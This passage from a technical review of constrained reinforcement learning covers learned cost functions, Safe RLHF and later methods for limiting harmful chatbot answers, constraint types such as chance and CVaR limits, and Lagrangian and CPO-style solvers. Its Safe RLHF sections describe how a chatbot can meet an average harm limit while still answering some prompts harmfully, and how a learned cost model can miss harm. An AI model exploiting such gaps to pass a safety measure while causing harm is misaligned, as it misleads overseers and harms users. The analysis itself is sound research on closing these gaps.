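Their remedy is a "dead zone", which replaces σ(cost) with σ(cost − δ) in the loss for an unsafe run. Because δ is positive, training pushes the costs of unsafe runs further up. They train the cost function first on stored comparisons and then on small batches of new labels while the policy is learning. During the second stage, they adjust δ so that the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the labelled share. Another term in the loss favours a wide spread of costs, because a policy learns slowly when all its runs have nearly the same cost.

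The table shows results for three simulated navigation tasks. Each cell gives the true cost followed by the return, averaged over five training runs. The first column of results is for an agent that had access to the true cost. The last column is for RLSF, an earlier method that learns a binary cost from people's judgements of segments.

| Task and cost limit | True cost known | Li and colleagues | Standard Bradley–Terry | RLSF |
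|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.7; 23.5 | 18.5; 23.4 | 27.0; 24.3 | 8.2; 5.8 |
| Push, 35 | 36.2; 4.8 | 34.9; 3.2 | 41.9; 4.1 | 20.1; 1.1 |
| Button, 40 | 38.3; 9.0 | 37.5; 8.7 | 50.8; 9.0 | 4.3; −2.0 |

The standard model's policies exceeded the limit on all three tasks, while RLSF's were so cautious that they barely did the tasks. On three further tasks with walking and running robots, the standard model's policies exceeded the limit on two. On the third, they stayed within the limit and earned more reward than the new method's, so the underestimate is only a tendency. The new method also stayed within the limit on two simulated driving tasks.

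The dead zone is a correction whose size still has to be tuned. Li and colleagues prove that it gives unsafe runs higher costs than the standard loss would, but those costs may still be wrong. With δ = 2 instead of 1, the costs were too high and the policy too cautious. On the Goal task, a version without the second round of labels had a true cost of 22.7, over the limit of 20. The method also assumes people's answers contain no errors, a strong assumption for judgements of comfort or risk. Part of the trouble comes from limiting the average cost, since a limit on the share of unsafe runs would need only the labels, not the sizes of the costs.

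### Harmful answers from language models

Researchers had already used the same combination of comparisons and labels to train language models. The usual way to make a chatbot helpful is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce answers with high predicted reward. A single score covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict when a user asks for help with something dangerous. In 2023, Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which separates the two.

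In Safe RLHF, annotators say which of two answers is more helpful, which is more harmful, and whether each one is harmful at all. The first judgement trains a reward model and the other two train a cost model. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) explains how the harmful/harmless labels fix the zero point of the cost. For each prompt, the cost model includes a hypothetical answer with a cost of exactly 0, and a harmful answer is one that is worse than this. The chatbot is the agent in a CMDP. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds a word or part of a word, and the cost is assigned when the answer is complete. The limit on the expected cost is 0, and another term in training keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour.

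The expectation averages over prompts as well as answers, and Peng and colleagues use an example with two prompts to show how this can hide harm. If the answer to the first has a cost of −10 and the answer to the second a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, so the chatbot satisfies the limit even though it gives a harmful answer to the second prompt every time. They call this "safety compensation". In one experiment, they started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer.

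A 0/1 indicator would remove part of this problem. Every safe answer would have a cost of 0, however bland it was, so it could not cancel out the cost of a harmful one. But the average still wouldn't show which prompts get harmful answers. If 50 of 1,000 prompts ask about poisons and the chatbot answers all 50 harmfully and the rest safely, its average cost is 0.05. Adding 1,000 harmless prompts to the test halves this average without changing the chatbot's answers to the original prompts.

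### Stricter limits on harm

Designers have kept the average mainly because it is easier to train with. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that the alternative, limiting the cost of every possible response, makes the problem hard to solve with neural networks. Peng and colleagues approximate this limit by replacing each cost with the larger of the cost and 0, so that very safe responses no longer contribute negative costs. The penalty then applies only to unsafe responses, and its weight rises as long as there are any.

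The cost model rated 44% of answers from Alpaca-7B, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, as safe before training, 91% after Safe RLHF and 96% after the new method. On a different set of prompts, GPT-4 rated 51% of answers as safe after Safe RLHF and 72% after the new method. The new method beat Safe RLHF under both judges, but the share of answers rated safe was much lower under GPT-4. The same cost model was used in training and testing, so it would miss the same kinds of unsafe answers in both.

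Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, still constrain the average cost but account for the uncertainty in measuring it. They set some prompts aside and train on the rest under a pessimistic limit. They then measure the costs of the trained model's answers to the reserved prompts and calculate an upper bound on its average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. They prove that the chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most a number the user picks. With that number set to 10%, they saw no failures in 30 trials, which would happen only about 4% of the time if the true failure rate were exactly 10%. In a separate comparison with one trial at each of five limits, Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest, while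 the new method met all five.

The guarantee still permits costs of −10 and 5, and it assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in training. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues also train their cost model on comparisons alone, without the harmful/harmless labels. Adding 5 to every answer's cost would leave all the comparison probabilities unchanged, so the data do not determine which answers have a cost above 0. The proof applies to the learned cost, whether or not that cost measures harm. Their evidence that it does comes from GPT-4, which judged the new model's answer less harmful on 46 of 100 test prompts and Safe RLHF's less harmful on 29.

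*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, takes the whole distribution of costs into account. They sort the costs of the trained model's answers and those of the original model from lowest to highest, and compare them rank by rank. They require the trained model's improvements to add up to a minimum amount, and a designer can give more weight to the worst answers. The version that counted only the worst answers produced 97% safe responses, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. Five of the seven weightings they tried beat Safe RLHF on this measure, and the other two scored 92% and 88%. The requirement adds up the improvements at ranks where the trained model is better without subtracting the losses where it is worse, so meeting it does not prove that the model is safer at every rank.

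The most ambitious approach limits the harm in each answer while the chatbot is writing it. InferenceGuard, which Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) present in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, does this without changing the chatbot's weights. It gives each answer a harm budget, subtracts the cost of each new piece of text, and includes the remaining budget in the state. Costs cannot be negative, so a polite opening cannot increase the budget for later harm. The program samples several continuations at a time, heavily penalizes those that have exhausted the budget or that a small trained network predicts will do so, and continues from the best.

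Ji and colleagues prove that if some policy can avoid an infinite penalty, the best policy stays within the budget "almost surely" (with probability 1). In their experiments, 91.04% of answers stayed within the budget when they started from Alpaca-7B, and 100% did when they started from Beaver-7B, which already had safety training. The theorem describes a perfect solution, but the program tries a limited number of continuations and may find none that is safe. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, to future work. The budget and the reported percentages also depend on a learned cost model, so if the model assigns a harmful passage a cost of 0, that passage uses none of the budget and counts as safe in the results.

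## Choosing what to bound: counts, probabilities and limits

A constraint indicator returns one value per state, so the user must choose which property of a whole run to limit. A limit of 0.05 on the average number of violations is a different constraint from a limit of 0.05 on the chance of any violation.

### From a count to a probability

Suppose a run lasts H steps, and let N be the number of steps at which the agent is in a forbidden state. N is the sum of the indicator's values over the run, so its expectation is the sum of the violation probabilities at the separate steps:

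E[N] = P(C(s₁) = 1) + P(C(s₂) = 1) + … + P(C(s_H) = 1)

If each step of a 100-step run has a 0.01 probability of violating the constraint, the expected number of violations per run is 1. Some runs may still have no violations, since half of the runs could have two and the rest none.

The violation probability is P(N ≥ 1). In Recovery RL, Thananjeyan and colleagues make it equal to the expected count by ending the episode at the first violation. In the mathematics, the agent then moves to an artificial state with no reward, no cost and no exit, so N can only be 0 or 1. The expectation of such a number is

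E[N] = 0 × P(N = 0) + 1 × P(N = 1) = P(N = 1),

and N = 1 exactly when some state in the run violates the constraint. The equality requires undiscounted costs, because discounting gives later violations less weight. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, prove the same result with one refinement. They charge the cost of 1 when the agent leaves the forbidden state, not when it enters, so that a run that starts in a forbidden state also has a risk of 1.

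Ending the episode at a violation can change the agent's incentives. If the agent loses one point for every step until it reaches the goal, a collision 100 steps from the goal saves it 100 points, and only the constraint discourages it from crashing. The designer could instead let the episode continue, add a bit to the state to record whether a violation has happened, and count only the first violation. The total is again 0 or 1, but after the first violation the agent has no reason to avoid a second.

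If every violation counts, N can be greater than 1, and two inequalities link the count to the probability. Let V be 1 if a run contains at least one violation and 0 if it contains none. In a safe run, V and N are both 0. In an unsafe run, V is 1 and N is somewhere between 1 and H. Every run therefore satisfies V ≤ N ≤ H × V, and averaging over runs gives

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] ≤ H × P(N ≥ 1).

The expected count is the violation probability multiplied by the average number of violations in an unsafe run. That average is between one and the horizon, so the expected count is at least the violation probability and at most the horizon times the violation probability. It equals the lower bound when no run has more than one violation, and the upper bound when every unsafe run has a violation at every step. In general, neither quantity can be calculated from the other without knowing how violations cluster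 within runs.

### Twenty-five violations in a thousand steps

In their Safety Gym experiments, Ray and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps and limited the expected, undiscounted sum of the indicator to 25. An agent can therefore spend 2.5% of its steps in violation. Compare two policies:

- The *scattered* policy violates the constraint at 25 randomly chosen steps in every episode.
- The *clustered* policy is perfectly safe in 39 episodes out of 40 and in violation at all 1,000 steps of the other one.

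Both policies have an expected count of 25, so both satisfy the limit. But the violation probability is 100% for the scattered policy and 2.5% for the clustered one. These are the highest and lowest violation probabilities possible with an expected count of 25, since the right-hand inequality rules out anything below 25/1,000.

An average cost per episode doesn't show how an agent's costs are spread across episodes. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) lists averages between 22.7 and 26.0 for agents on four Safety Gym tasks. Any of these figures could come from frequent small lapses or from a few episodes with very high costs.

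A user who wants a violation probability of at most 5% but can limit only the expected number of violating steps has to set that limit at 0.05. This is 500 times stricter than a limit of 25 and allows an average of one violating step in 20,000.

### Limits on the probability, the tail and the single step

An *expected-cost constraint* limits E[N], the average total over all runs. A *chance constraint* limits the probability that the total exceeds some level d: P(N > d) ≤ δ. With d = 0, it limits the probability of any violation and is called a *joint chance constraint*. "Joint" means that a run counts as safe only if all its steps are safe.

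*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst runs, such as the worst 5%. For the agents that Tetteh and Fleming trained with Constrained Policy Optimization, the CVaR for the worst 10% of episodes was about seven times the mean cost. Ray and colleagues use α for the share of worst runs included in the average, while *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses α for the share left out. A constraint with α = 0.9 would therefore cover the worst 90% of runs under the first definition and only the worst 10% under the second.

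A *per-step constraint* sets a separate limit on the expected cost at each step, which for an indicator is the probability of a violation at that step. An *almost-sure constraint* must hold with probability 1. It can apply to the total cost, as with the harm budget that Ji and colleagues gave each chatbot answer, or to the cost at each step. If the per-step cost is an indicator, a threshold below 1 forbids every violation and a threshold of 1 permits them all.

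The table applies these constraints to the two policies.

| Constraint | Scattered policy | Clustered policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost: at most 25 | 25, allowed | 25, allowed |
| Per-step: probability at most 0.025 at every step | 0.025, allowed | 0.025, allowed |
| Chance: cost above 25 in at most 5% of episodes | 0%, allowed | 2.5%, allowed |
| Joint chance: any violation in at most 5% of episodes | 100%, excluded | 2.5%, allowed |
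| CVaR: average of at most 25 in the worst 5% of episodes | 25, allowed | 500, excluded |
| Almost-sure total: at most 25 in every episode | 25, allowed | 1,000, excluded |
| Almost-sure per-step: no violations | excluded | excluded |

The joint chance constraint allows only the clustered policy, and the CVaR constraint allows only the scattered one, so neither constraint is a stricter version of the other. The per-step constraint treats the two policies the same, because each has a 2.5% chance of violation at every step. The policies differ only in whether violations at different steps occur in the same episodes.

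### Which constraints imply which

A policy that never violates the constraint satisfies all seven rows. The other implications depend on the numbers chosen. If every run costs at most d, then the worst 5% of runs also average at most d, so the almost-sure limit on the total implies the CVaR limit. The CVaR limit implies the expected-cost limit, because the average cost of all runs cannot exceed the average of the worst ones. The CVaR limit also implies that at most 5% of runs cost more than d, because if more than 5% did, the worst 5% would all cost more than d and so would their average.

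An expected-cost limit gives only a weak guarantee about bad episodes. By Markov's inequality, if the average of a non-negative cost is at most d, the share of episodes that cost k or more is at most d/k. If the cost counts violations and the limit is 25, up to 5% of episodes can have 500 or more violations.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven forms of constraint, not including CVaR. One of their theorems concerns replacing a joint chance constraint with an expected-count constraint that has the same limit. They call this a conservative approximation, meaning that every policy that satisfies the expected-count constraint also satisfies the chance constraint, but some acceptable policies are rejected. The clustered policy is an extreme case, because its violation probability of 2.5% is within a 5% limit but its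 expected count is 500 times the corresponding limit of 0.05.

By the same reasoning, per-step limits can give a joint guarantee. If the violation probability at each of H steps is at most δ/H, the probabilities add up to at most δ, so the chance of any violation is at most δ. A limit of δ at each step doesn't guarantee this. With a violation probability of 0.001 at each of 1,000 independent steps, the chance of at least one violation is 63%.

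Wachi and colleagues also show that per-step constraints can express constraints on totals. Suppose each run has a hard budget of three violations. As in InferenceGuard, the state includes the remaining budget, and the cost at each step must not exceed it. After the third violation the remaining budget is 0, so a fourth is forbidden. This works because the program can track the remaining budget at every step of every run.

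The corresponding result for expected costs is less useful in practice. Its per-step thresholds are the average remaining budget at each step, which depends on the policy, so a designer cannot set them before training. Choosing fixed thresholds instead changes the problem. Suppose an agent starts in a hazard, needs 25 steps to leave it, and is safe for the other 975. It meets an expected-cost limit of 25, but spreading that limit evenly gives a threshold of 0.025 per step, which the agent exceeds on its first step.

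### What a limit of zero means

If the limit on the expected count is 0, the left-hand inequality becomes P(N ≥ 1) ≤ 0, so the agent visits forbidden states with probability zero. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that an episode's total cost is zero exactly when none of its states violates the constraint. Any unsafe run with positive probability would therefore raise the average cost above zero.

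The argument works for any cost that cannot be negative. It fails for Safe RLHF, where negative costs can cancel out the costs of harmful answers. The argument still holds with discounting if the discount factor is positive, because each violation still adds a positive amount to the sum.

When the limit is zero, most of the differences between the constraints disappear. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) point out in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that limiting the count and limiting the probability then become the same problem. CVaR and almost-sure limits on the total also become equivalent to them, because an average of non-negative costs can be zero only if essentially all of them are zero.

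"Probability zero" is slightly weaker than "impossible". A robot that stops at a random point on a continuous floor has zero probability of stopping at any particular point, though it must stop at one of them. For a hazard that covers an area, the difference doesn't matter in practice.

The bigger difficulty is that the limit may be impossible to satisfy. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that a limit of zero turns their problem into one of robust control, in which the agent has to stay safe under every possible disturbance. Suppose a drone has to make a delivery, and on every route a gust has a one-in-a-million chance of blowing it into a wall. No policy then satisfies a limit of zero, but some satisfy a limit of two in a million. Geibel and Wysotzki consider it impossible in general to avoid error states completely, so they let the user choose an acceptable risk.

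A limit of zero also has a different meaning when the indicator is a learned classifier. If the classifier's output never quite reaches 0, as with Anwar and colleagues' network, no policy can meet the limit. A designer can round the output to 0 or 1 at a cut-off such as 0.5, but the limit then forbids only the states that the classifier labels as violations.

### Repairable damage and irreversible harm

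An expected-cost constraint suits repairable damage that adds up. Suppose each violating step does $2 of damage to a warehouse's shelves. A limit of 25 then caps the expected repair bill at $50 per episode. Over 1,000 episodes, the scattered and clustered policies both cost about $50,000, and a large company may not care which it has.

A small company might care about the difference between the two policies, because the scattered policy costs exactly $50 every time, while the clustered policy usually costs nothing but occasionally costs $2,000. If a bill of that size would be a serious problem, the company should limit the CVaR or put a hard limit on the total. A joint chance constraint would be a poor choice because it rules out the harmless-looking scattered policy and counts one scratch the same as a thousand.

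CVaR is useful only for a quantity that varies in degree. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies it to single steps in two kinds of task. In one, the quantity is the robot's speed, so the worst steps can be much worse than the others. In the other, navigation, the quantity is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If 2.5% of steps are violations, then half of the worst 5% are violations and the CVaR is 0.5, which is just the violation rate divided by 5%. CVaR would be more informative than the violation rate if the quantity were the number of violations in a run or the severity of each violation.

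When harm is irreversible, the constraint should address whether any violation happens at all. Chen and colleagues give the example of autonomous driving, where a single collision is unacceptable, but a car that has a violation on every trip can still satisfy a limit on the expected count. Geibel and Wysotzki use a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure gets too high. They consider it inappropriate to combine the harm from an explosion and the plant's output in one total when human lives are at stake. A joint chance constraint fits both cases, as does a zero limit if some policy can meet it.

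The user also has to decide what period the probability covers. A 0.1% risk of an accident per run becomes a 63% chance of at least one accident over 1,000 independent runs. Keeping the risk for the whole series below 1% requires a limit of about 0.001% per run, or one in 100,000.

The available software may lead users to choose a different constraint from the one they need. According to Wachi and colleagues, the main open-source libraries mostly implement expected-cost constraints and almost-sure limits on total cost. But users can still limit the violation probability with an expected-cost algorithm by ending each episode at the first violation, as in Recovery RL.

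### What each limit costs in reward

The yard problem shows how much the choice can matter. The short route earns 10 and enters the hazard with probability 0.1, while the long route earns 6 and avoids it. Suppose an agent that enters the hazard needs four steps to get out. An agent that takes the short route with probability p then has a violation probability of 0.1p, an expected count of 0.4p and an expected return of 6 + 4p.

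| Constraint | Highest permitted p | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 |
| Violation probability at most 0.05 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Expected count at most 0.05 | 0.125 | 6.5 |
| No violations | 0 | 6 |

A user who cares about the probability but limits the count gives up 1.5 of the 8 points available. Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on this loss. Expressed per violating step, it is

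λ × δ × (H − 1),

where δ is the limit and λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the price in reward of one violating step under the count limit. In the yard, an extra 0.4 expected violations earns 4 more points, so λ = 10. If a crossing takes 20 steps, the bound is 10 × 0.05 × 19 = 9.5, far above the true loss of 1.5. The bound allows for runs with violations at all 20 steps, while in the yard no run has more than four.

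A hard limit on total cost can also reduce the reward an agent earns. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the safest route has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3, and two other routes each have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5. If no run may cost more than 4, the agent has to take the safest route. If only the average cost has to stay within 4, the agent can take one of the other routes half the time and earn an average reward of 5.5.

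These calculations assume that the agent finds the best permitted policy, which is harder under some constraints than others. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) wanted to limit the violation probability for a humanoid robot and a small drone. Training directly on whether the whole episode was safe tended to stall. They suggest the signal may be too sparse. A humanoid episode has 500 steps, and one bit at the end doesn't show which of them caused the violation. They trained on a summed cost instead, with a limit strict enough to imply the probability limit, apart from a small error due to discounting. This gives the algorithm information at every step but excludes some policies that the original constraint would have allowed.

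Chance constraints are also more sensitive to errors in the cost. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) explains that a small error in a model can move many runs across the threshold at once. Suppose a policy has 26 violations in every run and a constraint classifier misses one in each run. The estimated average is 25 instead of 26, an error of 4%, but the estimated chance of exceeding 25 violations is 0% instead of 100%.

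Even a loose limit on the expected cost can greatly reduce the reward when the algorithm is imperfect. Ray and colleagues tested three constrained algorithms on 18 tasks under the limit of 25. The two that nearly met it earned only 24% and 33% as much reward as a standard unconstrained agent. The third earned 78% but often far exceeded the limit. Some of the lost reward is probably due to the algorithms, since all three had trouble with the four-legged robot. The loss was also greater on tasks with more hazards, where the better of the two safer algorithms kept 15% of the unconstrained return, compared with 51% on the easier tasks.

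A designer can measure this trade-off by training the same agent under several limits. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark in which most costs are 0/1 indicators, has an adjustable limit, which makes this comparison easy. If tightening the limit from 25 to 10 barely reduces the return, the designer has little reason to accept the extra violations that the looser limit allows.

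## Solving for a policy under a cost limit

A computer can directly solve a small CMDP with known transition probabilities. The calculation is easier if the unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each state, rather than the policy's action probabilities.

### A linear program over visits

The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often the agent takes each action in each state. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define it for a discounted problem as

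x(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …]

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries sum to 1. In a short problem without discounting, this factor and the powers of γ drop out, and x(s, a) is the expected number of times per run that the agent takes action a in state s.

A policy's return is a complicated function of its action probabilities, because changing what the agent does in one state changes how often it reaches later states. The occupancy measure x(s, a) already includes those effects. Apart from a constant factor, the expected return is the sum of x(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions, and the expected cost is the same sum with the cost in place of the reward.

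The entries have to be consistent with each other, since the agent cannot act in a state more often than it arrives there. For every state s′,

sum over a of x(s′, a) = (1 − γ) P(s₀ = s′) + γ × sum over s and a of P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a).

The left side counts actions taken in s′, and the right side counts runs that start there plus arrivals from elsewhere. The objective, these balance equations and the cost limit are all linear in x, so the problem is a *linear program*, which standard software solves quickly.

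The yard example has three unknowns: the frequencies of the short route (x₁) and the long route (x₂), and the expected number of hazard entries (h). The program is

maximise 10x₁ + 6x₂

subject to x₁ + x₂ = 1, h = 0.1x₁, h ≤ 0.05, and no negative values.

The two conditions on h keep x₁ at or below 0.5. The best choice is x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, for a return of 8. Dividing each action's entry by the total for its state turns this solution back into a policy, which takes each route with probability 0.5.

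The linear program also explains the coin toss. The allowed values of x₁ and x₂ form a line segment with a deterministic policy at each end. A linear objective is highest at an end, so without the limit the answer is "always short". The limit cuts the segment between its ends, and the best allowed policy is now at the cut, where it mixes the two actions. In larger problems the ends become corners, where the number of positive entries is at most the number of constraints. The balance equations account for one action per state, and one cost limit allows one more. This matches Feinberg and Shwartz's result that a single constraint requires randomising between two actions at no more than one point.

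The method's weakness is that it needs an unknown for every pair of state and action. Some Safety-Gymnasium robots have 88 sensor readings. Rounding each to one of ten levels would still leave 10⁸⁸ possible states, and the designer would need the transition probabilities for all of them.

### A limit that applies only at the start

*Dynamic programming* solves an ordinary MDP backwards from the last step, choosing the best action in each state given the choices already made for later states. This works because the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. That may not hold when a cost limit applies to the whole run.

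Suppose a gate in front of the yard is open in half of all runs, and a run ends with no reward and no risk if the gate is shut. The limit on the violation probability is still 0.05, measured before anyone knows whether the gate is open. The agent can then take the short route whenever the gate is open, because 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. But if the agent solves the problem again at the open gate with the same limit, the short route's risk of 0.1 is too high, and the agent has to toss a coin to decide whether to take it. The plan that was best at the start is no longer allowed, although nothing has gone wrong. A backward calculation that applied the limit in every state would produce the coin toss, which earns a fifth less than the achievable reward.

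Applying the limit separately in each state can also be too lenient. If there are two yards in a row and the agent uses the full 0.05 in each, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

*Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (Satija, Amortila and Pineau, 2020) addresses the second error by estimating the cost so far. Its backward value function gives the average cost of reaching the current state, which the agent can learn from the same runs it uses to estimate future cost. The method requires the sum of this past cost and the expected future cost to stay within the limit in every state. A policy that meets this requirement also meets the original limit, and the agent can again choose its actions one state at a time.

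The requirement is stricter than the one in the original problem, so Satija and colleagues accept that their policy may not be the best one. At the open gate, the past cost is 0 and the future cost of the short route is 0.1, so their rule would impose the coin toss. In their tests on a grid with pits, their agent kept to its limit better than one trained with an earlier state-by-state method, but earned somewhat less reward. Both agents broke the limit early in training because they started with random behaviour.

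### The price of a violation

Another approach is to replace the limit with a price. The *Lagrangian* of the problem is

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is zero or positive. The agent pays λ for each unit of cost above the limit and receives λ for each unit below it. With λ fixed, this is an ordinary MDP, and dynamic programming works again. The difficulty is finding the right λ.

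For the yard, with probability p of taking the short route,

L = 6 + 4p − λ(0.1p − 0.05) = 6 + 0.05λ + (4 − 0.1λ)p.

The coefficient of p changes sign at λ = (10 − 6)/0.1 = 40, the same threshold as for a fixed penalty on entering the hazard, so no fixed value of λ makes the agent choose the even split.

| Price λ | Best p | Highest value of L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 | 9 |
| 40 | any | 8 |
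| 60 | 0 | 9 |
| 80 | 0 | 10 |

For a policy within the limit, L is at least the return, because the agent receives no penalty and may receive a bonus. Each value in the last column is therefore an upper bound on the return of any permitted policy. The lowest bound is 8, which equals the return of the best permitted policy. This equality is called *strong duality*. The multiplier of 40 is also the rate at which the best return rises as the limit is relaxed. For example, raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 allows p = 0.6 and a return of 8.4, an increase of 0.01 × 40.

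For a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, strong duality follows from the theory of linear programs as long as some policy meets the limit. Bai and colleagues consider a wider class of problems with curved objectives and constraints, and there they assume *Slater's condition*, that some policy meets the limit with room to spare. The spare room also keeps the price from growing without bound. If a policy with return R₀ is below the limit by an amount φ, its Lagrangian is R₀ + λφ. At the best price this cannot exceed the best permitted return R*, so

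λ ≤ (R* − R₀) / φ.

The long route has a return of 6 and its cost is 0.05 below the limit, so the Lagrange multiplier is at most (8 − 6)/0.05 = 40.

Strong duality also depends on allowing randomised policies. If the agent must always take the same route, the best permitted return is 6 but the lowest bound is still 8. Neural networks raise a similar problem, because a network of a given size can represent only some policies, and training may stop at a local optimum.

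### Why the price oscillates

A learning agent doesn't know the right price in advance, so Lagrangian methods adjust it during training. After each batch of runs, the program sets

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. The price rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under.

In the yard, let the step size η be 100 and let the Lagrange multiplier start at 38. The agent takes the short route, its violation probability is 0.05 over the limit, and the multiplier rises to 43. The agent then switches to the long route, which is 0.05 under the limit, so the multiplier returns to 38 and the cycle repeats. Averaged over training, the agent takes each route half the time and earns 8, which is the right mixture. But each policy during training takes only one route, so an engineer who stops after an odd number of updates may get an agent with twice the permitted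 risk.

A neural network changes gradually, so p rises and falls in waves instead of jumping. While the price is below 40, each update makes the short route more likely, so p is well above 0.5 by the time the price reaches 40. p then starts to fall, but the agent is still over the limit, so the price keeps rising until p drops below 0.5. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes this delay as a well-known problem called *dual lag*. It makes the agent unsafe while the price is too low and overcautious while it is too high.

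### Constrained Policy Optimization and its rivals

Most methods for training a policy network estimate a *gradient*, the direction in parameter space in which the expected return rises fastest. The estimate comes from runs of the current policy, so it is reliable only for similar policies. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) therefore limits how far an update may change the action probabilities, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets a similar effect with simpler calculations. The set of policies that one update may reach is the *trust region*.

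In 2017 Joshua Achiam and three colleagues introduced Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which extends TRPO to constrained problems. At each update, CPO looks for the policy in the trust region with the highest estimated return whose estimated cost is within the limit. To make this problem solvable, it uses linear approximations of return and cost near the current policy. If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the limit, CPO takes a recovery step, which reduces the cost as fast as possible and ignores the reward. CPO calculates a new Lagrange multiplier at every update, whereas a Lagrangian method adjusts the old one. In principle, CPO's multiplier therefore doesn't lag, and CPO can keep the agent within the limit throughout training.

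In 2019, Ray and colleagues compared the two approaches on Safety Gym and found that the simpler Lagrangian approach kept to the cost limit much better. They tested Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO against CPO, which earned far more reward. They measured how far each agent's final cost exceeded the limit of 25, as a share of the excess for an unconstrained PPO agent. The shares were 2.6% for PPO-Lagrangian, 1.8% for TRPO-Lagrangian and 59% for CPO. On tasks with the four-legged robot, CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more than the unconstrained agent did.

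Ray and colleagues attribute this to errors in CPO's approximations, and note that it contradicts the 2017 results. A Lagrangian method makes similar errors, but it responds to the measured cost, so its multiplier keeps rising while the agent is over the limit, whatever the reason. Ray and colleagues also left out the original CPO's learned predictor of failures, tuned each algorithm by hand, and trained each one only three times per task.

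Later results for CPO are better. In tests by Belouadah and colleagues, again with a limit of 25, CPO had an average cost of 26.9 and a return of 22.6 on a task in which a simple robot drives to a series of goals. PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 22.0 and a return of 21.8. CPO still exceeded the limit on several tasks, but by much less than in 2019. The two comparisons used different software, so part of the 2019 gap may have come from the implementation rather than the method.

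### A correction that depends on the slope

Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO) is a Lagrangian method that also corrects for dual lag. The correction acts as soon as the agent exceeds the limit, without waiting for the Lagrange multiplier to rise.

The size of the step needed to bring the cost down to the limit depends on how steeply the cost changes with the network's parameters. Suppose the average cost is 30 and the limit is 25. If changing the parameters by one unit can lower the cost by 10, the agent needs to move only half a unit. If it lowers the cost by 1, the agent needs to move 5 units. In general, the distance is the excess divided by the slope. The gradient of a standard quadratic penalty is instead proportional to the excess times the slope. Here, that makes it ten times as large in the steep case, where the agent needs to move only a tenth as far, so the update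 is likely to overshoot.

Belouadah and colleagues correct this by dividing the penalty by the square of the slope. While the agent is over the limit, the price in its update becomes

λ + α × (C(π) − d) / slope²,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets what fraction of the excess the correction aims to remove. The added term is zero for any policy within the limit. They prove that the original problem and the modified one therefore have the same solutions, in the sense that the same policies satisfy the standard conditions for an optimum. Training itself is guaranteed only to approach a point that nearly satisfies those conditions, which need not be the best policy overall.

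CSPO was compared with 11 other methods on nine simulated tasks, with each method trained five times. On all four navigation tasks, CSPO had the highest return among the methods that met the limit. When it exceeded the limit on the task with a series of goals, it took an average of 3.1 rounds of training to get back within it, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian. For a hopping robot, the figures were 2.3 and 20.7. CSPO did less well with a two-legged running robot, the HalfCheetah, where its return was about 2,010, while three other methods that met the limit had returns between 2,750 and 2,870.

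A quadratic penalty alone accounts for much of the faster recovery. APPO, an earlier method in the comparison, adds such a penalty without adjusting for the slope. It took 4.1 rounds to recover on the navigation task and recovered faster than CSPO on three of the nine tasks. The slope is also an estimate from a limited number of runs. Belouadah and colleagues clip and smooth it to keep the correction stable. They warn that it may be unreliable when costs are rare or change abruptly, and both are true of an indicator that stays at 0 until the robot touches something.

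### What breaks at a limit of zero

When the limit is zero, no policy can stay strictly below it, because the number of violations cannot be negative. The slack φ is then zero, so the bound (R* − R₀)/φ no longer restricts the Lagrange multiplier.

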